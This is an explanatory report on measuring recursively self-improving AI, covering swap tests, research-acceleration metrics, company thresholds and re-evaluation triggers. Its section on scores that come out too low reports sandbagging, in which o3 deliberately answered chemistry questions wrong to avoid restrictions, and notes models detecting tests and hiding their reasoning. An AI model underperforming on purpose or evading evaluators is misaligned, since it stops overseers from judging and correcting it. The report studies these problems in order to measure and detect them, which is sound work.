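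*Hyperagents* separates the two in its version of 3 November 2026, which came out after Chen, Zhu and Zheng had finished their search. The table shows the gain in accuracy after 50 rounds, with five runs per row.

| What moved to the new field | Median gain | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.00 and 0.13 |
| The task agent | 0.100 | 0.00 and 0.56 |
| The improver | 0.620 | 0.55 and 0.66 |
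| Both | 0.630 | 0.54 and 0.63 |

The rows for "nothing" and "the improver" form a swap test because they start with the same task agent and differ only in the improver. The worst run with the evolved improver gained far more than the best run with the initial one. The evolved improvers had developed general practices, such as logging every version's scores and noting which changes had gone too far, that were useful for graders as well as paper reviewers.

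The initial improver was a weak baseline, though. Its designers deliberately kept it simple, and it usually failed to produce a grader that answered in the required format. A handwritten grader scored 0.670 on the same test, slightly better than the graders the evolved improvers built. The evolved improvers' advantage also shrank once the initial improver could edit itself. After 200 rounds, the system that started with the initial improver did almost as well as the one that started with an evolved improver.

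In one case from the same experiments, agents got better at their task but not at improving themselves. The researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the new fields by rewriting its instructions by hand, and its agents reached 0.590 on paper review. When the researchers moved those agents to mathematics grading, the agents' improvers produced no gains in 50 rounds.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test on AIDE², swapping the agent that does the rewriting. They reason that a loop can accelerate only if the agents it discovers drive it better than the agent that discovered them. The test had two arms, both starting from version 47, the best agent after the first 50 steps of their main run. In one arm, version 47 also did the rewriting. In the other, Weco's production agent did, as it had in the main run. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps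 with different seeds.

The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 as the improver and 0.782 with the production agent. The arm with version 47 got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the other arm after about 40, so version 47 might improve agents faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive and claim only that version 47 is not obviously worse as the improver.

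These final grades may not have been able to separate the two improvers. The main run had ended at 0.778, so all three averages are within half a point of each other, and the grade may have a ceiling near there that any competent improver reaches in 50 steps. The grade is also the score the loop used to choose its rewrites. A proper audit would run the six final agents on outside benchmarks, which Srikanth and colleagues didn't do.

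### Why the tests stay small

The ignition test had to grade about 300 complete research agents. AIDE²'s main run took eight days for 100, so at that pace the test would take 24 days if its runs took place one after another. This yields only three observations of each improver, because a 50-step run has a single outcome. The runs also vary a great deal. If the loop accepts a worthless rewrite early on, every later step builds on it.

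With three runs per arm, a difference must be about three times the typical spread between runs for a standard statistical test to detect it reliably. Detecting a difference equal to the spread takes about 17 runs per arm, or 1,700 graded agents in a test like this one. The final audits would probably cost less than the runs. The agents' spending caps on three of the four outside benchmarks add up to at most $875 per agent.

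Tests that need less computation usually involve simpler tasks. Zelikman and colleagues could run many comparisons because checking a short program takes seconds, and they warn that a computationally demanding scoring function would make their method hard to use. *Hyperagents* falls in between, using about 84 million tokens for a 100-round run. At the published rates, its four-way comparison in mathematics grading would use roughly 440 million.

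### How often researchers test the improver

Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured how common such evidence is. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 are studies with a working improvement loop, and 90 of those call their own system recursively self-improving.

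Of the 90 studies, 60% evaluated the final system on tasks that weren't used in any selection. Only 22% ran the full loop at least twice and audited the results, and 73% ran it once or didn't report the number of runs. A single run can't show that a loop reliably produces gains, even if its final system passes a good audit.

Twenty-six of the studies claim a better improver. The table sorts them by the comparison they offer as evidence.

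| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test with a matched budget | 4 |
| Swap test without a stated matched budget | 3 |
| Evolving improver against a frozen one | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as with a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The four are STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS. Sivia compared its initial procedure for updating skills with its learned one, starting both from the same skill. MASS had two generations of a model optimise workflows for the same tasks. Of the 23 studies that made any comparison, 22 report that the proposed process did better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined 20 well-known works that another survey had selected. Eight of these claim a better improver, and only STOP ran a matched swap test.

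The 60% figure is probably too high. The AI assistant and a person independently labeled the random sample of 30 studies. They disagreed on 177 labels, and a third reader sided with the person on 174 of them. Under the corrected labels, 45% of the 22 sampled studies that call their systems recursively self-improving had untouched evaluation tasks, and 14% had audited reruns. The sample is small, but the assistant seems to have given papers too much credit for independent evaluation.

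The count of four swap tests is more reliable, because an independent reader examined every study that claimed a better improver or seemed to test one. This reader agreed with the original classification on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. There were 16 disagreements of all kinds about these comparisons, and eight were only about whether the paper had stated an equal budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng then applied a stricter rule that excluded the comparisons in SwarmRSI and *Hyperagents*. Of the two, only SwarmRSI is among the 26 studies. Adding it and the three swap tests without a stated matched budget would raise the count to eight, still a minority.

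The census has other limits. It leaves out work on similar systems that doesn't use the phrase, and it counts experiments that researchers ran but didn't report as missing. With only 26 studies, the 15% share that ran a matched swap test has a confidence interval of 6% to 34%. The field is also moving quickly, with 106 of the 173 papers appearing after August 2026.

### Testing the version after next

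A swap test usually grades successors on ordinary tasks, such as bug reports or mathematics problems. But in a self-improving loop, each successor also has to build the next version. To measure how well version 2 does this, the developer must let it build version 3 and then judge version 3. Version 3's most important ability is also building its successor, so judging it fully requires a version 4, and so on. If this argument is right, no developer can ever fully test a system's ability to build its successor.

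*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes extending the test by one more step of self-improvement. An updated improver produces two revisions of itself, one using what it has learned from new repairs and one with its earlier knowledge frozen. These two improvers and the one they came from each revise a learning procedure for robots, and the researchers train fresh robots with the results. The improver that used the new knowledge must beat both others. This design separates the effect of learning from that of having another try, but it requires training four robot learners on real hardware for each random seed, even if each improver needs only one candidate. Each further step would require more training.

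The usual reply is that developers don't have to follow the chain, because they can separately test the skills needed to build a successor. These include diagnosing failures from logs, writing code to an exact specification and designing experiments that tell two explanations apart. Developers can set such tasks at a level the current version struggles to solve, provided that it or a simple program can check the answers. The tasks can use other people's code, even though the new version will later apply these skills to its own.

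How well this works depends on how closely the substitute tasks resemble the real job, and the evidence is mixed. The improvers in *Hyperagents* learned to improve paper reviewers and robot rewards, and that skill carried over to mathematics graders. However, Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite work on self-modifying coding agents in which an agent's benchmark score can differ from the performance of the agents it produces. Zelikman and colleagues likewise warn that an improver that is better at practice tasks need not be better at improving itself. For example, some of GPT-3.5's improvers replaced random strings in a few lines of the program they were working on. This often left a short solution working, but not the improver's own, longer code.

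A developer can check the substitute tasks by occasionally running a full swap test and seeing whether both methods rank the improvers in the same order. If they do, the developer can use the substitute tasks to make decisions between full tests. The check needs repeating as the improver changes, especially if the loop has started to select for high scores on the substitute tasks, because those scores may then stop reflecting how good the improver is.

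The regress is also a weaker objection to a limited claim. As evidence that improvement is compounding, Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for repeated swap tests in which the later improver's advantage grows over a stated number of rounds, along with the total cost. A developer can test a claim about the next three versions by building and auditing them, but no finite series of tests could establish that every later version will also be a better improver.

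## What do developers and outside evaluators measure today, and what do those tests miss?

A swap test of a whole AI company would need two copies of the company, one working with the earlier model and one with the later. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers and outside evaluators use less direct measures. They grade a model on fixed tasks, test how well it can improve AI by having it do AI research, or track how fast a company's models are getting better, whatever the reason.

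### How long a task can the model finish?

The best-known measure of a model is its time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and treats the typical time they need as the length of the task. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

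Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all four-hour tasks, and its odds of success double whenever the task length halves. Its odds are 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, at one hour. The agent therefore has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, though people often take it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The professionals lack the background knowledge that an employee would have, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between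 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and always failed another third.

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) traces the growth of this horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

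These figures depend on the tasks in the suite. When METR (2026) replaced its suite with a larger one in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the new estimate was within the older one's margin of error. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the suite is unrealistic and that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample. Every task has automatic scoring, none involves working with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. METR had itself acknowledged these differences from real work.

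In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A self-modifying system that designs poor evaluations shouldn't choose the test its own changes must pass.

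### Grading the model as an improver

The time horizon measures a model together with its harness. It doesn't show what the model can do for another AI system. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* tests that with four research problems. Every model gets the same starting point, the same hardware and 12 to 30 hours, and submits one result for each problem. A result scores 0 if it is no better than the starting point, 0.5 if it matches a chosen reference and 1 if it reaches the theoretical best. The index is the average of the four scores.

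The table shows the best of 27 models on each problem as of 15 October 2026. Bits per byte is the average storage each character of text needs, so lower is better in the first two rows.

| Problem | Starting point | Reference | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.24 | 1.25 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Train a small language model | 1.37 bits per byte | 0.85 | 0.82 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
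| Improve the harness of an AI judge | 50% agreement | 93.6% | 81.5% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Retrain a model to answer financial questions | 35.4% | 59.4% | 44.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, about 0.38. All the models start from the same place with the same hardware, so the index is close to a swap test between models. The main difference is that Vals AI doesn't equalise spending on each model's own thinking, which ranged from $30 to $2,901 on the financial problem.

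Of the four problems, the financial one is the most informative about self-improvement, because the model has to change another model's parameters. Of the 27 models, 18 submitted something worse than the model they were given. Kimi K3 detected that all its retrained versions were worse and submitted the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted a version that scored 3.5%. Both received 0 because the scale has no negative scores, but in a real loop Gemini 3.8 Flash's submission would have ruined the system, while Kimi K3's would have done no harm. The scale also gives a lot of credit for small gains just above the starting point. GPT-6 Astra received a score of 0.08 for a gain of 0.08 percentage points, which is less than one correct answer among the 378 graded.

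Each result comes from a single run, so small differences in rank mean little. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the much newer Claude Opus 5 at improving the judge, but with one run each, that may have been luck. Some of the models handled this problem better than the index does. When identical harnesses got different scores, Qwen 3.8 Max began submitting unchanged copies between its candidates as a null control to measure the noise.

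METR also compares the cost of AI agents and human researchers. Its "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes, is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models, with up to $10,000 per run, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make the training 1% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The estimate of human effort is very uncertain, and newer models may do much better.

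Anthropic gives every model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks (*When AI builds itself*, 2026). Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the useful comparison is between models on the same code.

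Finding speed-ups and choosing what to work on are different skills. To test the second, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The trend across models is informative, but because the 129 moments were chosen because the researcher had erred, we can't infer much from the 64% figure about whether the model has better judgement than a researcher.

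### Measuring work inside a company

Companies can also measure how well agents do their researchers' actual work. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs but only 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

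Those figures are much lower than METR's. The best models succeed about half the time at a week's work on METR's tasks, but at only roughly three hours' work inside OpenAI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. It estimates that agents can do tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes in Google's. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long.

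Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about present capabilities, and that seems right for everyday research work. But the company figures are a poor way to compare successive versions, because the tasks aren't fixed. OpenAI warns that researchers may hand over different work as the models improve. If they give a better model vaguer and harder requests, its success rate may stay flat even though it is more capable.

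Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measures how the company divides its work between people and AI, which is not the same as capability. Anthropic also reports that its staff use Claude for projects that nobody would otherwise have done, such as fixing long-neglected faults. If Claude leads a lot of this extra work, its share can rise while people lead as much work as before. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings behind the estimate, and they may share a bias with the model they are rating.

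Counts of code have a similar weakness. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Staff surveys are no better. In a March 2026 poll of 130 researchers, the median estimate was that the model multiplied their output by four. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that informal polls in October gave figures of up to 12, which METR regarded as very weak evidence.

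### Has a company crossed its own threshold?

The leading companies' frameworks set how capable a model must be before they need stronger safeguards, and each includes a threshold for AI research. Anthropic's, as Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The highest level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or new generations of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year has one threshold for substantially faster AI progress and another for fully automating the work of any of Google's AI research teams. These thresholds mostly concern how fast a company's research advances, so developers can't check them by testing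 a single model.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report in which Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Anthropic's next report, in August, stated that its models had not reached the threshold. Anthropic then let METR examine this claim from inside the company for 11 weeks.

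METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A threshold of 2 falls well inside both ranges, so the measurement can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it has, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

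It is even harder to establish how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check this figure. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR also says that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

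Averaging benchmarks into an index doesn't avoid the problem of weights either. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On mathematics alone Astra scores 170, a record, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A company that cares mainly about automating its own programming should probably rank them the other way round. And a high index doesn't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the index, tried six models on tasks from its own staff. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

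### Tests that run out

A benchmark saturates when the best systems solve nearly all of it. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The best scores on SWE-bench, where the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 50%, went from low single digits to saturation in two years. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers, saturated in 15 months.

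A system that scores 97.6% can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it becomes. A gate that used such a test would reject most real improvements, and luck would play a large part in the few changes it accepted. The test would still be useful for detecting losses, since a drop to 80% would be obvious, so developers have good reason to keep old benchmarks that no longer show progress.

The time horizon has no maximum score, but it too is limited by the difficulty of the tasks in the suite. METR can estimate an agent's horizon only if the agent succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the data gave little indication of how long a task it could complete. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range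 is more than three doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite.

Harder tasks solve this problem only for a while, and they are expensive to make. Measuring how long people take on a three-week task requires at least one person, and preferably several, to spend three weeks on it. For the longest tasks, METR has often had to rely on estimates of human time. Results on new tasks also can't be compared with older models' results unless the evaluator runs those models on the new tasks.

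### Scores that come out too low

A test measures what a system did under particular conditions, while its developer or a regulator may need to know what it could do. One reason these can differ is weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluator didn't use enough effort, tools or computing to bring out the system's best performance. METR tries to prevent this by using a small set of development tasks to choose a harness for each model and fix failures unrelated to ability before running the main tests. Vals AI used off-the-shelf harnesses and acknowledges that better tools or more computing could change its results. The choice of harness can have a large effect. In AIDE²'s tests, a small model in a well-designed harness slightly outscored a much stronger model in a poor one.

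An agent's budget also affects its score. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails it, so METR checks afterwards whether each model had enough tokens. The analyst Peter Wildeford points out that companies can also run their own models with far more computing power than an outside evaluator could afford.

Poor elicitation is especially misleading when a developer compares two versions of a model. If the new version gets a carefully adapted harness and the old one gets the default, gains from the evaluator's work will look like gains in the model. A system that can edit its own harness can do this work itself, so even a careful audit of the starting version may be a poor guide to what the same model will be able to do after a few rounds of edits.

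A system might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes a scenario in which OpenAI's o3 learned that a high score in chemistry would prevent its release. In some runs, it deliberately got answers wrong. The scenario was artificial, but the incentive is plausible if high scores bring restrictions.

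In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied how well evaluators could detect models that hide some of their ability. One team built such models, and another couldn't reliably tell them apart from ordinary ones. Asking the models to try harder didn't reliably recover the hidden ability, but a small amount of further training on the task did. Such training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a jump in score doesn't prove that a model had been holding back. That hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the upper limit of a system's ability.

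Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's tests, Anthropic reported that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated behavioural tests. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, that model showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor.

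Awareness of being tested distorts tests of behaviour the most, because a model may act better when it believes somebody is watching. On a test of capability, evaluators want the model to try its hardest, so awareness makes the score too low only if the model also has a reason to do badly. Evaluators can look for both awareness and such a reason in the model's written reasoning, but the UK institute reported in December 2026 that recent models solve more problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

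### How long does a result last?

Even a perfect evaluation describes only the version tested. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and AIDE² accepted seven rewrites of its research agent in eight days. By the time METR had finished testing one of those agents, AIDE² would probably have accepted several newer versions.

Companies have mostly dealt with this by setting triggers for new tests. Early versions of their frameworks measured change in effective compute, which is the computing used for training, adjusted for better algorithms:

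- OpenAI (December 2023) called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute.
- Google DeepMind (May 2024) aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.
- Anthropic (October 2024) required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

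All three companies have since rewritten these documents, but the old rules show the difficulty. A compute trigger works for a company that trains a larger model every few months, but a system that rewrites its harness won't set it off, because such changes use hardly any training compute. AIDE², for example, made all its gains without changing a parameter.

The time limits in the second and third rules cover changes of this kind, at least in principle. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure the combined effect of such improvements. But calendar time is a good substitute only while progress is steady. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, they make about as much progress in six months as the company expected in a year when it wrote the rule.

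A trigger based on measured capability avoids both problems. The developer runs a quick automatic test after every change and orders a full evaluation when the result has moved by more than a set amount since the last full evaluation. If the developer instead compared each version only with the one before, many small gains could add up without triggering a full evaluation. OpenAI's 2025 framework has elements of the trigger method, since it pairs automatic tests with slower expert studies and covers minor updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. The method relies on the quick test, which can saturate, and a self-modification loop that sees the test results will start to optimise for them.

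Another approach is to restrict who can use a new version until it has passed more tests. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. The first review matters more for self-improvement, because a model can start to help build its successor as soon as staff have access to it. Outside evaluators used to see a model only around the time of its release, but METR's work at Anthropic included three internal models stronger than any the company had made public.

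Companies have adopted nearly all of these rules voluntarily, and most can change them when they like. OpenAI has called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose signs of progress towards recursive self-improvement, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports.

### Is every modification a new system?

The simplest rule would be to treat the system as new after every change and test it from the beginning. The argument for this is that people are bad at predicting the effects of changes. A few lines in a harness can matter more than a new model, and an edit that helps with one kind of task can cause losses elsewhere, as many did in RSI-Env. A developer who tests only the changes that look important will miss some of those losses.

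An obvious objection to retesting a system after every change is the time it would take. At METR's speed, full evaluations of AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites would take 7 to 14 weeks to cover eight days of progress. A system that writes a note to its memory after every conversation would count as a new system hundreds of times a day. Constant retesting on the same tasks would also gradually turn the audit into a signal that guides development. The rule could make systems less safe if developers delayed repairing faults to avoid weeks of tests.

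Regulators of other products have faced the same problem, and their compromise is to assess planned changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the maker will test each one and what result counts as acceptable. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning after release don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the first assessment.

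Such a plan might let the coding agent add notes to its memory and edit its file viewer, as long as each new version passes a fixed set of tests and never scores more than two points below the last audited version on any kind of task. A change to the model's parameters, the improver or the gate would need a full audit. The plan would cover most of what the agent does day to day. But someone has to foresee the changes, and developers build self-modifying systems partly in the hope that they will find improvements nobody thought of.

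## Would it be easier if the system could change only its hardware?

Retesting a system after every change takes a lot of work because almost any edit to its harness or model parameters can alter its answers. If a developer allowed only hardware changes, the system could move to a faster processor, add memory or design a new chip for itself, but its code, parameters, prompts and stored notes would have to stay the same. The developer would then only have to verify that the same program runs properly on the new hardware.

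The main reason to expect measurement to be easier, given by Hall (2007) in *Self-improving AI*, is that all ordinary computers can run the same programs, so "a difference in speed does not imply a difference in ultimate function". With enough time and memory, a slow machine can work out anything that a fast one can. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, similarly expects better hardware to speed a system up, and thinks that only new algorithms would make it better at improving itself. Yampolskiy adds that versions of general-purpose software are hard to compare because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. Two versions that compute exactly the same function can't differ in that way. The distinction is also intuitive, since a person whose mind ran on a computer would probably accept a faster processor more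 readily than a rewrite of the mind's own algorithms.

Speed can still matter a great deal. Hall imagines software that is as intelligent as a human but thinks 1,000 times as fast. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall finds it hard not to consider such a mind strictly more powerful than a human one. Faster hardware raises a system's measured capability if the test sets a deadline, but not if it fixes the amount of computation.

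No published study seems to have tested whether measurement is easier when a system can change only its hardware. The four cases below and their suggested tests therefore rest on reasoning about how programs and machines work, supported by experiments run for other purposes.

### The same answers, sooner

Some programs do a fixed amount of computation for each answer, as when an image classifier passes each picture through its network once. A language model comes close to this when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.5, under this condition, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 62 minutes. A chip ten times as fast would produce the same answers in a tenth of the time, so the estimate would not change.

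The developer has to check whether the new machine gives the same answers and how much faster it is. If the answers match for every input, the system's score on any benchmark without a time limit stays the same, whatever weights the tasks have. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence would stay the same too, because their agent and environment take turns and the length of a turn doesn't affect the result.

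Proving that the answers match is more realistic for a hardware change than for most other changes. No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike, but here the developer is comparing two machines that run the same program. A program is a series of simple instructions, so a proof that every instruction has the same effect on both machines covers every program, including a language model that nobody fully understands.

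Such proofs now take less time and labor. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing AI agents, took a system from application software down to a chip design in five weeks, with each layer verified to a stated standard. Earlier verified systems took expert teams years. A proof about a design doesn't cover manufacturing defects, so the developer still has to test the finished chip.

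A strict ban on code changes would be impractical, because a new chip usually needs new kernels, the short programs that carry out a model's basic operations on particular hardware. For example, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), each new family of models still needs new kernels on Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip. The developer has to let kernels change and then check that the new ones compute the same function as the old ones.

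*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes AI agents that optimised three kernels for a language model on an accelerator with little documentation. After 12 days the kernels ran about 9.3 times as fast as the official versions. Timings on the device were noisy, so late in the run the loop accepted a change only after repeated comparisons with the best kernel so far. A lucky timing can lead the loop to accept a kernel that isn't really faster, as a lucky score can mislead selection elsewhere, but the mistake does less harm here because the model's answers are no worse if the new kernel computes the same function.

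### Programs that search until time runs out

A chess program with one minute per move examines more positions on a faster machine and may choose a different move. Many language-model agents work the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the faster a machine produces tokens, the more reasoning a model can do in a given time. The developer can't require such a program to give the same answers on the faster machine, because better answers are the reason for buying it.

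But the developer can estimate the gain before the new machine exists. In 30 minutes, a machine ten times as fast performs the same steps that the old machine performs in 300. Suppose the coding agent has 30 minutes for each bug, and the developer has 50 new bug reports:

1. The developer runs the agent on the old machine with 30 minutes per bug. It fixes 21 bugs and uses up to 25 hours of machine time.
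2. The developer runs the unchanged agent on the old machine with 300 minutes per bug. It fixes 27 bugs and uses up to 250 hours, or five hours on 50 machines working side by side.
3. The predicted gain from the faster machine is six bugs, subject to the usual sampling error.
4. When the new machine arrives, the developer runs the agent on it with 30 minutes per bug. A result far from 27 would suggest that the machine isn't doing the same work.

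Unlike most measurements of a self-modifying system, this estimate isn't inflated by selecting for lucky scores, because the loop hasn't picked the best of many candidates.

Two details can make the estimate wrong. An agent that can see the time may plan differently for 300 minutes than for 30, so the developer should slow its clock to a tenth of normal speed. A faster processor also doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for outside services. Suppose each step takes a minute on the old machine, with 48 seconds of computing and 12 seconds of waiting. On the new machine a step takes 16.8 seconds, so the agent fits about 107 steps, not 300, into 30 minutes, and the old machine should get 107 minutes per bug.

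*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much six models gained from larger token budgets. The table gives the average gains.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
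| TerminalBench (computing tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

If a faster machine let a model use ten times as many tokens before its deadline, the model might gain about 12 points on hard mathematics and almost nothing on medical conversations.

The 12-point gain is a rough figure, since the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and the margin is ±11 points. McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit many answers and gave credit if any was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. More time can therefore lower a program's score if it keeps revising after reaching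 a good answer.

The gain also depends on the budget a system starts with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, far more than the last few million tokens added on TerminalBench. The gain depends on the model too. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving earlier than the newer ones, so the developer needs to measure each model separately.

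A faster machine could reverse a comparison between two systems. *Infrathon* (2026) tests how well models speed up the software that AI runs on. OpenAI's Astra led Anthropic's Claude by 84.0 to 79.2 with a quarter of the full time budget, but Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0 with half of it. Doubling the machine's speed could have much the same effect as doubling the time, so a self-modifying system that chose its harness on slow hardware may have chosen the wrong one for fast hardware, although *Infrathon* did not test this.

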